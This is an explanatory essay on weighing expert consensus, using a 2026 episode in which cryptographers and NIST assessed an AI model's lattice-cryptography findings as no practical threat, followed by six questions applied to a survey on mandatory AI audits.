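In November 2026 a group of cryptographers agreed that a discovery by an AI model was not a threat, a conclusion officials could use almost immediately. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model had found new results in lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard math problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on such problems to resist future quantum computers. One of them, ML-KEM, already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to Martin (2026), in *AI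 ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel whose website lists 21 cryptographers. Rumours spread over the next two weeks, including a false claim that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used system. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with machine-checked proofs, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards.

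The panel could agree quickly partly because its central claim was narrow. The cryptographers had to determine whether a new quantum attack, described in one of the papers, was a practical threat to the current standards. They calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions, vastly more than the best known attacks need. The attack's advantage comes as one parameter of a lattice system grows, but NIST's standards keep that parameter fixed at 256 and increase their security in another way.

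Other people could also check the evidence. The proofs established that the attack works, but a verified proof does not necessarily settle what a result means for security, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Somebody still had to estimate the resources needed to use the attack on real systems, which cryptographers do routinely. The day after publication, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

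CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. This information would show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is secure.

Not every specialist trusts these systems. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now advocate relying on ideal lattices, a closely related type with even more structure. The post criticised a 2012 paper whose authors included Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, who are both on the panel. Experts who helped develop a technology have a reason to defend it, but in this case outsiders can check the cost estimate without trusting them. The panel also took some account of the underlying worry by recommending new standards with more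 varied designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". How much efficiency to give up for that extra protection is a value judgment.

NIST had chosen the standards and so had an interest in defending them, which makes its confidence weaker evidence than the panel's calculation. But NIST, not the panel, has the authority to keep or replace them. Organisations deciding whether to continue adopting the standards needed to hear from both.

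That same week, officials and companies agreed about a separate matter that outsiders could not check. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the government would not say which systems it meant, and the experts who could have explained were staying quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that their unpublished research posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

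The secrecy may be justified, since publishing the details could help attackers. But outsiders then have to rely on the word of officials and of the companies that made the discoveries. Organisations could still act sensibly without knowing more. The public evidence already favours moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the lattice attack needs. The secret discoveries might affect how fast an organisation should move, but probably not whether it should.

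### Six questions about a claimed consensus

Suppose a minister wants a law requiring outside audits of powerful AI models, and cites the 2023 survey in which 98% of experts endorsed such audits. The answers to six questions would show how much the survey supports the law.

1. Which claim do the experts agree on? They agreed that companies should commission audits, not that a law should require them.
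2. Which group agrees? It was small, and about half its members worked for AI companies. The 41 people who did not reply might have answered differently.
3. What evidence do they have beyond their opinions? The researchers did not ask for reasons, so the minister would have to look elsewhere for data on how many flaws audits catch.
4. Who dissents, and why? One respondent disagreed, for unknown reasons. More importantly, RAND's panel was sceptical of mandatory audits. The minister should find out whether its members doubted the audits themselves or only the chances of passing and enforcing a law.
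5. Which value judgments does the recommendation contain? Someone has to decide how much delay a given reduction in harm is worth, and whether developers or taxpayers should pay for the audits.
6. What would change the decision? In the earlier example with invented figures, the possible flaw would do an average of $25 million of damage. An audit that costs $8 million, including a four-week delay, is worth having if it catches the flaw more than 32% of the time. With a six-week delay the cost is $11 million, and the audit has to catch the flaw more than 44% of the time.

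The answers give the minister little reason to pass the law immediately, but a good reason to test the audits. Since company staff supported audits in 2023, some developers might agree to join a trial. Engineers could plant flaws in a set of models and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors caught 60%, the audits would be worth their cost even with a six-week delay, and the minister could go ahead even if some experts still objected. If they caught 20%, the audits would cost more than the damage they prevented, no matter how many experts had endorsed them.
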